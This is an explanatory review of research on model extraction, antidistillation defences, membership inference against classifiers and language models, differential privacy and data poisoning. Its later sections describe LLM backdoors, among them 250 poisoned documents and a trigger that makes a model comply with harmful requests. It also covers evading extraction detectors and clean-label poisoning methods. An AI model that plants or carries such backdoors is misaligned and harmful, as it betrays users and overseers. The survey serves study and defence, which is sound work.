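Ding, Cui and colleagues tried a compromise in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). A small extra model removes self-talk from the main model's reasoning and reorders the intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the rewritten reasoning, but student models of various sizes learned less from it than from the original.

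### Spotting a copyist by his questions

A single question about medicine or programming looks the same whoever asks it, so detectors look at many questions together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare a batch of incoming questions with batches from ordinary customers and raise an alarm if the two differ more than ordinary batches usually differ from one another. (The measure of difference is called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD.)

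With 1,500 questions per batch, the detector caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest ones. When attackers' questions made up 10% of a batch, it caught 93.7%, and at 5% it caught 59%.

The detector did much worse in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests ten defences under common conditions. Two of its authors, including the first, had also designed the detector, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The study ran this detector and two older ones on two attacks, in batches of 50 questions. One attack, QEDKS, generates its questions from templates and follow-ups. The other, SeqKD, takes them from a fixed pool, 80% of which is prompts from real chatbot users.

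| Detector | Template batches caught | Ordinary-question batches caught | Honest batches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

The last column comes from only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm, and a zero doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The smaller batches may also have weakened MMD. The failure on ordinary questions matches that of Atli and colleagues' filter on images resembling the customers' own.

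Spreading the work over many accounts makes detection harder too. The campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the July prompts to OpenAI only four per user at their peak. Neither would fill a batch of 1,500. Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payments and synchronised timing. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. That count reflects OpenAI's enforcement effort, but it doesn't measure how many copyists OpenAI missed or how many honest customers it cut off.

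### Altering the answers

The three US agencies advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected copyists, so that training on them is less useful. The benchmark tested three ways of doing this. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) shifts the victim model's choice of tokens towards those likely to mislead a student model. DOGe trains the victim model to give answers that student models learn less from. Trace Rewriting rewords each answer before it is sent.

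The victim was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and the substitute started from a public model with 7 billion. Each attack used 1,000 questions. SODA, the third attack, trains the substitute to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The table gives the substitute's average accuracy on six tests, and how many percentage points each defence added or removed.

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
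|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only one defence lowered the substitute's score by more than about one point, and it did so against only one attack. In two cases, the substitute scored slightly higher with the altered answers.

The defence's small effect may be partly due to the test. In a related experiment with Llama models, SeqKD's accuracy was 60.70% after 100 questions and 60.54% after 10,000, which suggests that most of the substitute's ability came from its starting weights. If so, the victim's answers contributed little that a defence could take away. The effect could be larger against companies that collect millions of answers to carefully chosen questions.

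Libon and colleagues found that ADS had a larger effect on school mathematics problems. It cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also cut the victim model's accuracy by about 20%, so an honest customer would get noticeably more wrong answers.

A copyist can recover much of the performance lost to the defence. Libon and colleagues found that simple cleaning of the altered answers, followed by ordinary training, improved the student model significantly. With twice as many queries, the student did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, at least at the defence's three weakest settings. At stronger settings, honest customers would have to repeat their questions more often to get a right answer, and a copyist who repeated queries just as often recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

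Letting users supply the first word of the model's reply raised the student's accuracy by a further five percentage points. Some services offer this feature, but Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to hinder copying without affecting honest customers at all. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two people who ask the same question usually get different answers. Their method still varies the random choices over time within each account, but makes them match across accounts when the questions are similar. Someone with one account sees nothing unusual, while a copyist who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets many near-repeats.

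In the simplest version, a copyist who asks 100 times from each of 50 accounts gets 100 different answers instead of 5,000. The gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on new ones typically shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so the gap would be about seven times as large with 100 answers as with 5,000 (√50 ≈ 7.1). In tests on mathematics and programming, students trained on such answers did worse. The method should help less when a copyist sends different questions from each account, and it doesn't protect against a copyist who needs only a few accounts.

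Some altered answers carry a hidden statistical mark meant to show later that a model learned from them. In the benchmark, these marks often did not show up in the trained substitutes. Another test in the benchmark measures how often a suspect model agrees with the victim on a set of questions. When three real copies were each compared with four unrelated models, the copy scored higher in only two of the twelve pairs. Such evidence could not settle whether a company accused of distillation had done it.

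If a provider alters its answers only for suspicious traffic, most honest customers are unaffected. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and a defence that reduces accuracy as much as ADS does, 997 of every 1,000 batches of honest questions would get normal answers. The other three would get about a fifth fewer correct answers, and the customers who sent them might never find out why, because the changes are meant to be subtle. A copyist who asks ordinary questions may not raise an alarm, and would then get unaltered answers too.

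## Does a stolen architecture or a substitute reveal who was in the training data?

An attacker who wants to know whether a hospital trained a model on a certain patient's record usually has the record already. Kurian and colleagues state that model extraction assists this attack, and it might do so in two ways. A stolen architecture could help the attacker predict how the victim model would treat the record if it had been trained on it and if it had not. A substitute could give him a copy to query in private for as long as he likes.

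### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers a model's error on the training records, so the model usually ends up more confident about them than about similar new records. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that got 99.94% of their training images right and 93.63% of new ones, but the *loss* was 71 times as high on the new images. Loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it is higher when the model is unsure, even if its answer is right.

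Some training records are much easier to detect than others. A model will probably classify a typical photograph of a horse correctly whether or not it trained on that photograph, but it may get a very odd one right only by memorising it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, added 1,000 images with random labels to CIFAR-10 and found them far easier to detect than ordinary training images. A patient with an unusual history may therefore be at more risk than an attack's average success rate suggests.

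Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, ranked records by how much they improved a model's accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, membership inference had a true-positive rate 10.2 times as high for the most useful CIFAR-10 records as for the least useful. The useful records tended to be easy, which seems to contradict the finding about odd images. Part of the explanation may be that one of the attacks singled out records far from the model's decision boundary, where easy records tend to lie anyway.

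### From shadow models to a likelihood ratio

High confidence alone doesn't show that the victim model trained on a record, because the record may just be easy to classify. In the attack by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker therefore trains shadow models on data he knows. He collects their probabilities for images inside and outside their training sets, and trains another network to tell the two groups apart. He then gives that network the victim's probabilities for the record in question.

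Carlini and his co-authors improved on this by considering each record separately. In their *likelihood-ratio attack* (LiRA), half of the shadow models train on the record and half don't. The attacker takes the probability *p* that each model gives to the correct answer and turns it into a score, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, so he fits one normal distribution to each half and calculates:

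Λ = N(*s*; μ_in, σ²_in) ÷ N(*s*; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here *s* is the victim's score, N(*s*; μ, σ²) is the height at *s* of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and "in" and "out" mark the shadow models that did and didn't train on the record.

Suppose the scores follow N(4, 1) for models that trained on a patient's record and N(2, 1) for models that didn't. The victim gives the correct answer a probability of 97.8%, which is a score of 3.8. This is 0.2 from the first mean and 1.8 from the second, so Λ = e^(−0.2²/2) ÷ e^(−1.8²/2) = e^1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of membership.

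Training new models for each batch of records takes a lot of computation. An *offline* version of the attack takes less, because the attacker trains only "out" models, before he knows which records he will ask about. He then checks how often a non-member would score as high as the record did, which in the example is 3.6% of the time.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Most people the attacker could ask about are probably not in the training data, so a result with odds of 5 to 1 can still leave membership unlikely. If one candidate in 100 is in the data, the odds of membership start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 5 to 99, which leaves a 95% chance that the victim never trained on the record.

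Researchers therefore measure the share of members an attack correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) while keeping the share of non-members it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) very low. To keep false positives at 0.1% in the example, the attacker should flag only scores above about 5.1. Only 14% of members score that high, and a score of 3.8 is well below the cutoff.

Average accuracy can hide this completely. Carlini and his co-authors compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anyone. Their measurements on real attacks show the same problem:

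| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every record with a low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that even these tests overstate how well the attack works. The victim models were overconfident on their training data, half of the candidate records were members, and the researchers set the threshold using the victim's own scores, which a real attacker couldn't do. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA on CIFAR-10 with the threshold set from the attacker's 256 shadow models, aiming for 0.1% false positives.

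| How the owner trained the victim | Accuracy on new images | Members found | Share of flagged records that are members, if 1% of candidates are | The same, if 10% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 93.6% | 10.2% | 51% | 92% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 22% | 73% |
| With those measures and a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.6% | 5% | 37% |

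The measures were ordinary, such as varying the training images more and using dropout. Owners have good reason to take them anyway, since the best-protected victim was also the most accurate. That model had a different architecture from the others, so pretraining may not fully explain its results. Carlini and his co-authors had seen the opposite trend, with more accurate models leaking more, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to leakage. The ratio between the loss on new images and the loss on training images was a better guide and tracked the attack's success across 41 configurations.

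### What the right architecture adds

LiRA's shadow models are supposed to resemble the victim. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training hyperparameters. A poor match could mislead the attacker badly. If the shadow models were less confident than the victim, with mean scores of 3 for members and 1 for non-members instead of 4 and 2, a score of 3.8 would seem to favour membership by 37 to 1. If they were more confident, with means of 5 and 3, the same score would count slightly against membership.

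In experiments, using the wrong architecture usually weakens the attack much less than this. Carlini and his co-authors attacked CIFAR-10 models that other people had trained and published. Against a ResNet-34, LiRA identified 5% of members at 0.1% false positives with matching shadow models, and 4% with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 shadow models. In further tests, guessing the wrong optimiser also weakened the attack only slightly. Guessing wrongly how the owner had varied the training images, for example by flipping or shifting them, weakened it more than any other mistake.

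The attack worked just as well when the shadow models trained on entirely different images of the same kind, but it found fewer members when the images came from another source. An attacker would therefore do better to learn how the owner collected and varied the data than to learn the architecture. A chip running the finished network leaks the architecture but not how the owner varied the images, because that step happens only during training.

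In *GLiRA*, Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024) tried a larger mismatch, with VGG-16 shadow models against a ResNet-34 victim. They also trained shadow models by distillation, so that each learned to reproduce the victim's logits on the attacker's own images. The table shows the share of members that the offline version of each attack found at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Data | Ordinary shadow models, right architecture | Ordinary shadow models, wrong architecture | Distilled shadow models, right architecture | Distilled shadow models, wrong architecture |
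|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30% | 3.18% | 6.14% | 4.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.13% | 6.62% | 17.62% | 14.65% |
| CINIC-10 | 3.18% | 3.89% | 5.02% | 4.93% |

With ordinary shadow models, the right architecture helped on CIFAR-100 but did slightly worse than the wrong one on the other two datasets. Distillation helped on all three. The attacker found more members using distilled models with the wrong architecture than ordinary models with the right one, so the victim's answers helped more here than knowing its architecture.

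*ML-Leaks* (2019) had earlier suggested the same. Salem and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and cut the number of shadow models to one. But they reported average performance, which is weak evidence that the attack can identify anyone with confidence.

Even with a perfect match, which records an attack flags depends a good deal on chance. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole attack on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. At a very strict threshold, two repetitions agreed on about half of the records that either had flagged, and twelve repetitions agreed on only 7.6% of the records that any had flagged. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was much more stable. The same randomness in training limits how closely a substitute can copy its victim.

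### What survives in a substitute

A functionally equivalent copy keeps the whole membership signal, so any attack that relies on the victim's probabilities works equally well on the copy. The owner can't see the attacker's queries to the copy or charge for them.

But LiRA needs few queries to the victim. Carlini and his co-authors identified 5.6% of members with one query per record. Adding a mirror image of the record raised this to 7.5%, and querying 18 versions of the record raised it to 8.4%, but using 162 versions brought no further gain. Unlimited private queries would therefore add almost nothing for an attacker who already gets probabilities from the service and wants to test a few records.

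The copy is more useful if the service returns only labels. An attacker can then estimate the victim model's confidence by gradually altering the record until the label changes, which takes many queries. With a copy, he can run those queries without using the service. He could also read the copy's probabilities directly, but they may be wrong if he made the copy from labels, because he can't recover the scale of the logits from labels alone.

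A substitute made by distillation is trained on the attacker's queries, not on the owner's data, so a simple membership test on it would mostly identify the attacker's own query images. Suppose the victim model gives an unusually confident prediction for one patient's scan because it memorised that scan. The substitute is unlikely to learn this unless the attacker sent the scan to the victim, and in that case the attacker already has the victim's answer, which the substitute can at best repeat.

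A substitute can still reveal some information about who was in the victim's training data. Memorising one record may also change the victim's answers to similar inputs, and the substitute can learn those answers. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski and co-authors found that distillation gives the victim's training data only limited protection. Their attacks could succeed even when nobody had queried the victim on any of its training records. They worked best when the attacker could poison the victim's training data or when the distillation data resembled it.

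In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021), Li and Zhang used a substitute to attack services that return only labels. The attacker has the victim label his data, trains a substitute on it, and uses the substitute's loss on a record as a clue to whether the victim trained on that record. This worked in their tests, but they measured average performance. Carlini and his co-authors note that label-only attacks can match the average accuracy of attacks with shadow models, and they leave open whether label-only attacks work at low false-positive rates.

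### Using substitutes for comparison

The distilled models in *GLiRA* were useful because they had lost most of the membership signal. Each showed roughly how the victim would have answered if it had not been trained on the record. If the victim gives the correct answer a probability of 98% and the substitutes give it about 88%, the difference suggests that the victim was trained on the record. The attacker still has to query the victim about the record to make this comparison.

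Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, extended the idea so that the attacker's models also show how the victim treats members. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains "out" models to match the victim's probabilities on his own data. The correct class and the most likely wrong class count more than the others, about four times as much when there are ten classes.
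2. He makes "in" models by training each "out" model a little longer on selected records with their true labels. By default, these are the 100 records in each class on which the victim has the lowest loss.
3. He compares the victim's score for the record in question with the average "out" score for that record and the average "in" score for selected records of the same class.

The result is (*s* − *s*_out)² − (*s* − *s*_in)², where *s*_out and *s*_in are the two averages. A high value suggests membership. In the earlier example, the result is 1.8² − 0.2² = 3.2. Half of that is 1.6, the exponent in the LiRA calculation, so the two methods agree when both bell curves have a variance of 1. Du and colleagues don't estimate the variance, which is one reason ten models are enough.

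To see what the imitation contributed, they kept the rest of the attack the same and changed only how the attacker trained his models. These are the shares of members found at 0.1% false positives:

| Training of the attacker's models | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the victim's answers | 0.69% | 1.46% |
| Standard distillation | 1.09% | 2.46% |
| Imitation | 1.86% | 3.42% |

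Learning from the victim's answers made the attack much faster and more than doubled its success on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the offline version of LiRA took 142 hours on one GPU and found 0.94% of members, while imitation took less than 7 hours and found 3.42%. The advantage was smaller when the attacker could train his own models on the records in question. In that setting, imitation found 19.8% of members on CIFAR-100 and LiRA found 18.0%.

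The attacker did not need the victim's architecture. Du and colleagues report that the attack was only slightly less successful when the imitations had a different one, which they attribute to the imitations learning to behave like the victim whatever their structure. When the imitations learned from labels alone, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.42% to 2.03%. The method still compares the imitations with the victim's own probabilities, so this wasn't a full test of a label-only service.

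This is the best direct evidence that a substitute helps with membership inference, but it should be read with caution. In the same tests, *GLiRA* did no better than LiRA on CIFAR-10, finding 0.90% of members compared with LiRA's 0.94%, whereas Galichin and colleagues had reported a clear improvement. The benefit of distillation may therefore depend on the experimental setup. Du and colleagues' victims also trained on only about 10,000 images each, and on CIFAR-10 they classified 99.7% of training images correctly but only 90.4% of new ones. Jebreel and Sánchez did not test imitation, so it isn't clear how well imitation would work on their better-trained models.

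Imitation is also easier to notice than LiRA, because the attacker has to send the victim thousands of his own images, while LiRA needs at most 18 queries for each record it tests.

### Does it help to see the weights?

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether seeing a model's weights helps an attacker work out who was in the training data. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible attack depends only on the model's loss on the record being tested. An attacker who knows the correct answer for that record can calculate the loss from the model's probabilities, so seeing the weights would add nothing.

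Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr reported in the same year that weights do help. Someone who has them can calculate the *gradient*, which shows how the weights would change if the model trained on the record again. If the model has already learned the record, they would change little. Their attack used the gradient and did better on average than attacks that used only the model's answers. Carlini and his co-authors accept that gradients improve average performance, but ask whether they help at low false-positive rates.

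Jebreel and Sánchez conclude from later work that any gain from access to the weights is usually marginal. In 2024, however, Suri and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that the best possible attack needs the weights. Their *inverse Hessian attack* uses the weights and gradients to estimate how a record would have affected training.

Bai and colleagues compared this attack with seven others on models that owners had adapted from public pretrained networks. LiRA did best in most of the tests. The inverse Hessian attack had a considerable advantage on PatchCamelyon, a collection of medical images with two classes, but only when the training set was large. The attacker must also know every training record except the one he is asking about. The attack is therefore well suited to an owner checking his own model, but few thieves would know that much about the training data.

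On this evidence, an attacker who can already get probabilities from the victim model gains little by stealing its weights. He gains more if the owner returns only labels or heavily rounded probabilities, because the stolen weights let him calculate the exact probabilities.

### The two papers behind the claim

Kurian and colleagues cite two papers for their statement, but neither tests whether stealing a model's architecture or weights makes membership inference more successful. Shokri and colleagues show why models similar to the victim are useful for comparison, but these shadow models are not stolen and don't have to reproduce the victim's answers.

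*Whispering MLaaS*, by Shukla and colleagues, shows that a timing side channel can reveal membership without any theft of the model. *GLiRA* and the imitation attack support the claim better than either of the cited papers, but much more for substitutes than for stolen architectures.

### Large language models

Membership inference works less well on language models. In 2021, Carlini and his co-authors attacked a small GPT-2 trained 20 times on the same sentences. Their attack, LiRA, found 1.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 27.6% for CIFAR-100. Large language models are typically trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise any one passage.

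*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest relevant test of LiRA on language models. Hayes and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with up to a billion weights. The attack did better than chance, but under practical conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. (AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) For many individual passages, the verdict changed so much between training runs that it was no better than random guessing.

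Cost is another obstacle. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million. At that price, 256 shadow models would cost about $1.4 billion, and even ten would cost $56 million. Stealing the architecture would save little, since nearly all of the money goes on training.

A company that adapts a public language model to a few thousand private documents may be more exposed to membership inference. Bai and colleagues tested adapted image models, and most attacks found more members when there were fewer training examples per class. Du and colleagues did not test generative models, so their results don't show whether imitating a language model would help an attacker find its training data.

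### A guarantee that holds after theft

Most defences against membership inference make it harder for an attacker to read the signal. *Differential privacy* limits how much signal the model can contain. It is a property of the training method, and it requires that adding or removing any one record should barely change which models the training is likely to produce:

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

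D and D′ are any two training sets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible models. A smaller *privacy budget* ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. No attack can therefore have a true-positive rate above e^ε × (false-positive rate) + δ. Ignoring δ, with ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can expect to find at most about 0.27% of members.

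This limit holds even if the attacker has the architecture, all the weights and unlimited computing power, because the inequality applies to the trained model itself. It also covers anything the attacker calculates from the model, including a substitute trained on its answers. An owner who trains this way doesn't have to keep the model secret to protect the people in the data, though they may still want to for commercial reasons.

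The usual method, *DP-SGD*, caps how far any one record can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the total. Du and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against their imitation attack. The last column is calculated from the formula, ignoring δ.

| Training | ε | Victim's accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Most that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 90.41% | 3.42% | No limit |
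| Cap only, no noise | Infinite | 81.46% | 1.57% | No limit |
| Cap and a little noise | Over 1,000 | 49.76% | 0.32% | 100% |
| Cap and more noise | 31 | 37.55% | 0.15% | 100% |
| Cap and most noise | 4 | 32.10% | 0.12% | 5.5% |

The noise reduced the attack almost to chance, which would be 0.1%, but it also ruined the classifier's accuracy. An owner can usually reduce that loss by training on more data or starting from public weights. The measured protection was much better than the guarantee. At ε = 4, the guarantee allows an attacker to find 5.5% of members, more than this attack found with no defence. The guarantee is weaker because it has to cover the most exposed record and every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

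Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that differential privacy may be unnecessary for models that behave nearly the same on training records and new ones. That is reasonable if the owner cares about the average record and known attacks, but it is less reassuring for someone with a rare disease, whose record may be one of the few the model has memorised.

The definition protects single records, so a person with several gets a weaker guarantee. If ε = 1 for each record, the guarantee for someone with five records is ε = 5. The definition also doesn't hide general facts. If a model learns that a symptom usually means a certain disease, an attacker can use that to guess a patient's diagnosis, whether or not the patient's record was in the training data.

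Shukla and colleagues report that their timing attack can detect members even in a model trained with differential privacy. This seems to conflict with the privacy guarantee, because a model's running time depends on its weights, the input and the machine, and an attacker could measure the same thing with a stolen copy. If the training met the definition of differential privacy, the guarantee limits timing attacks as it does any other attack. A large ε would make that limit weak enough to allow the result, and a mistake in how the owner applied the method could also explain it.

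## Does a stolen architecture or a substitute make data poisoning easier?

The last attack on Kurian and colleagues' list is data poisoning, which they call "input poisoning". An attacker may prefer it to an adversarial example when he can't change the input he wants misclassified. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. He can't alter the competitor's emails, but he can send his own to the company's staff. If the filter's owner trains the next version on his emails, they may change how the filter treats the competitor's.

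Poisoned data can affect a model only through future training. An attacker who copies the network in a factory camera is therefore too late to poison the current version. He has to get data into the training set of the next version, and the copy helps him only as far as that version resembles the current one. If the company trains only on photographs that its own staff take and label, he may have no way to insert poisoned data, even with a perfect copy.

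### Backdoors made without a model

A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, which Kurian and colleagues cite, the trigger was a pair of glasses. The researchers added pictures of people wearing the glasses to a face-recognition training set and labelled them all with one target person's name. The network learned to connect the glasses with the name, so anyone who wore them could pass as the target.

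The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With 57 doctored images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who only wanted the system to mistake one particular photograph for the target needed five noisy copies of it.

The average person had only about 470 of the 600,000 images, so the 57 pictures were a noticeable part of what the network learned about the target. The attacker also needs a good deal of access, because somebody has to label the pictures with the wrong name. Chen and colleagues have in mind an insider or an intruder in the team that collects the data.

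The paper is an odd source for the claim that extraction helps poisoning, because the attacker it describes needs no knowledge of the model. The researchers even argue that attacks built around a known model may fail once the owner retrains it or switches to another.

Language models can learn backdoors in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

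The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

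The same held when Souly and colleagues poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service OpenAI offers its customers, without access to the model's weights.

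An attacker can write such documents without a copy of the model. Getting them into the training data may not be hard, since much of it comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions on a computer might need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a model before release.

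Bouaziz and colleagues used a model to compute training texts that teach a language model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data. A stand-in for the victim model could therefore help an attacker hide a backdoor from someone who searches the data for it.

### Why some poisons need a stand-in

A backdoor also requires the attacker to control the input when the model is used, for instance by wearing the glasses. Researchers have also studied poisons that make a model misread one chosen, unaltered input. In the most worrying version, the poisoned images still look like they match their labels, so an honest person can label them. The attacker needs a model to work out the very small changes that add up to the error he wants.

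Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as a problem with two levels:

Choose changes Δ that minimise L(F(*t*, θ(Δ)), wrong label),

where θ(Δ) are the weights that minimise the average of L(F(*x*ᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), *y*ᵢ).

Here F is the network, *t* is the chosen input, L is the error, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the training images and their labels. The lower line represents the owner's training run, and the upper line represents what the attacker wants from it. The attacker's changes to the images affect the answer for *t* only by changing the weights that training produces.

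A much simpler model shows why the attacker has to know something about the training. Suppose a machine measures one number for each part and sets its cutoff halfway between the average good part and the average faulty part. It is trained on four good parts that measure 2 and four faulty ones that measure 8, so the cutoff is 5. The attacker wants it to accept a part that measures 5.5. He adds one part that measures 7.5, labelled good, to the training data. The average for good parts rises to 3.1 and the cutoff to 5.55, so his part passes. If the owner had used medians instead of averages, the cutoff would have stayed at 5, because the median of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7.5 is still 2.

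For a neural network, the attacker needs to know how changing a pixel would change each trained weight. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives an exact formula that uses a table with a row and a column for every weight. This table has about 1.2 billion entries for the digit network and would have more than 600 trillion for ResNet-50. An attacker could instead simulate part of the training. According to Geiping and colleagues, an earlier attack called MetaPoison did this using computation equal to nearly 9,000 passes through the training data.

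Either way, the attacker can't do the calculation on the real network, because the owner hasn't trained it yet. He does it on a stand-in and hopes the result transfers.

### Colliding with the target

Shafahi and colleagues avoided simulating the training by assuming that most of the network would stay fixed. Many owners download a published network and train only its last layer for their own task. An image's *features*, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from it, are then the same before and after the owner's training.

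The attacker starts with a base image *b*, say of a dog, and looks for a poison *x* that minimises

‖f(*x*) − f(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²,

where f gives the features, *t* is the target, a picture of a fish, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. The result looks like a dog to a person but has nearly the same features as the fish. When the owner trains the last layer to call the poison a dog, the fish ends up on the dog side too.

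One poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and the network's accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The task made the attack easier than usual because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images and could therefore fit every image perfectly, including the poisoned one.

When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of another network, an attack with a single poisoned image failed. The early layers learned to distinguish the poisoned image from the target, and the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class. The attack needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint image of the target blended in, to succeed about 60% of the time.

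The attacker in these tests knows the network's weights as well as its architecture. Shafahi and colleagues consider this reasonable because so many owners start from public networks, whose weights the attacker can download. If he has the wrong network, its features differ from the victim's, and the collision may not happen in the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) deals with this by preparing the poisons on several networks at once.

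### Matching the direction of training

Geiping and colleagues found a poisoning method for networks that the owner trains from scratch. Training on the target image with the wrong label would soon produce the error the attacker wants, but he can't add that image to the training set. Instead, he calculates the gradient that the mislabelled image would have produced, which shows how it would change each weight. He then alters other images until their combined gradient points in the same direction.

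Suppose a network has two weights and the mislabelled target would push them by 3 and 4. Poisons that together push them by 6 and 8 point in the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between the two pushes is 1. Poisons that push them by 4 and −3 don't help, because their push is at right angles to the target's and the cosine is 0. The attacker changes the poisons to make the cosine as large as possible, and ignores the size of the push because it varies greatly during training.

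The attacker needs one trained network, which can be public. On ImageNet, the calculation took less than four hours on a graphics chip, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. When the researchers altered 0.05% of the images, or about 650, a newly trained ResNet-18 gave the chosen wrong answer 80% of the time.

In that test, the substitute had the same architecture as the victim. Geiping and colleagues tested substitutes with a different architecture on the benchmark from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020). In this benchmark, the attacker alters 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and each success rate is measured over 100 trials.

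| Stand-in networks | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each of the three architectures | 49% | 38% | 35% |

A single ResNet-18 did fairly well against MobileNet-V2, which Geiping and colleagues describe as similar, but badly against VGG11. Adding three more ResNet-18s didn't improve the result on VGG11. The mixed group raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35% and did only slightly worse on the other two.

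These figures give an estimate of how much knowing the architecture helps the attacker. If he knows that the victim is a ResNet-18, he can use four ResNet-18s and succeed 55% of the time. If he knows only that it is one of the three architectures, he can use the mixture and succeed 49% of the time. With 100 trials, this difference of six percentage points could be chance. An attacker who would otherwise have used only ResNet-18s against a VGG11 gains much more, perhaps 27 points.

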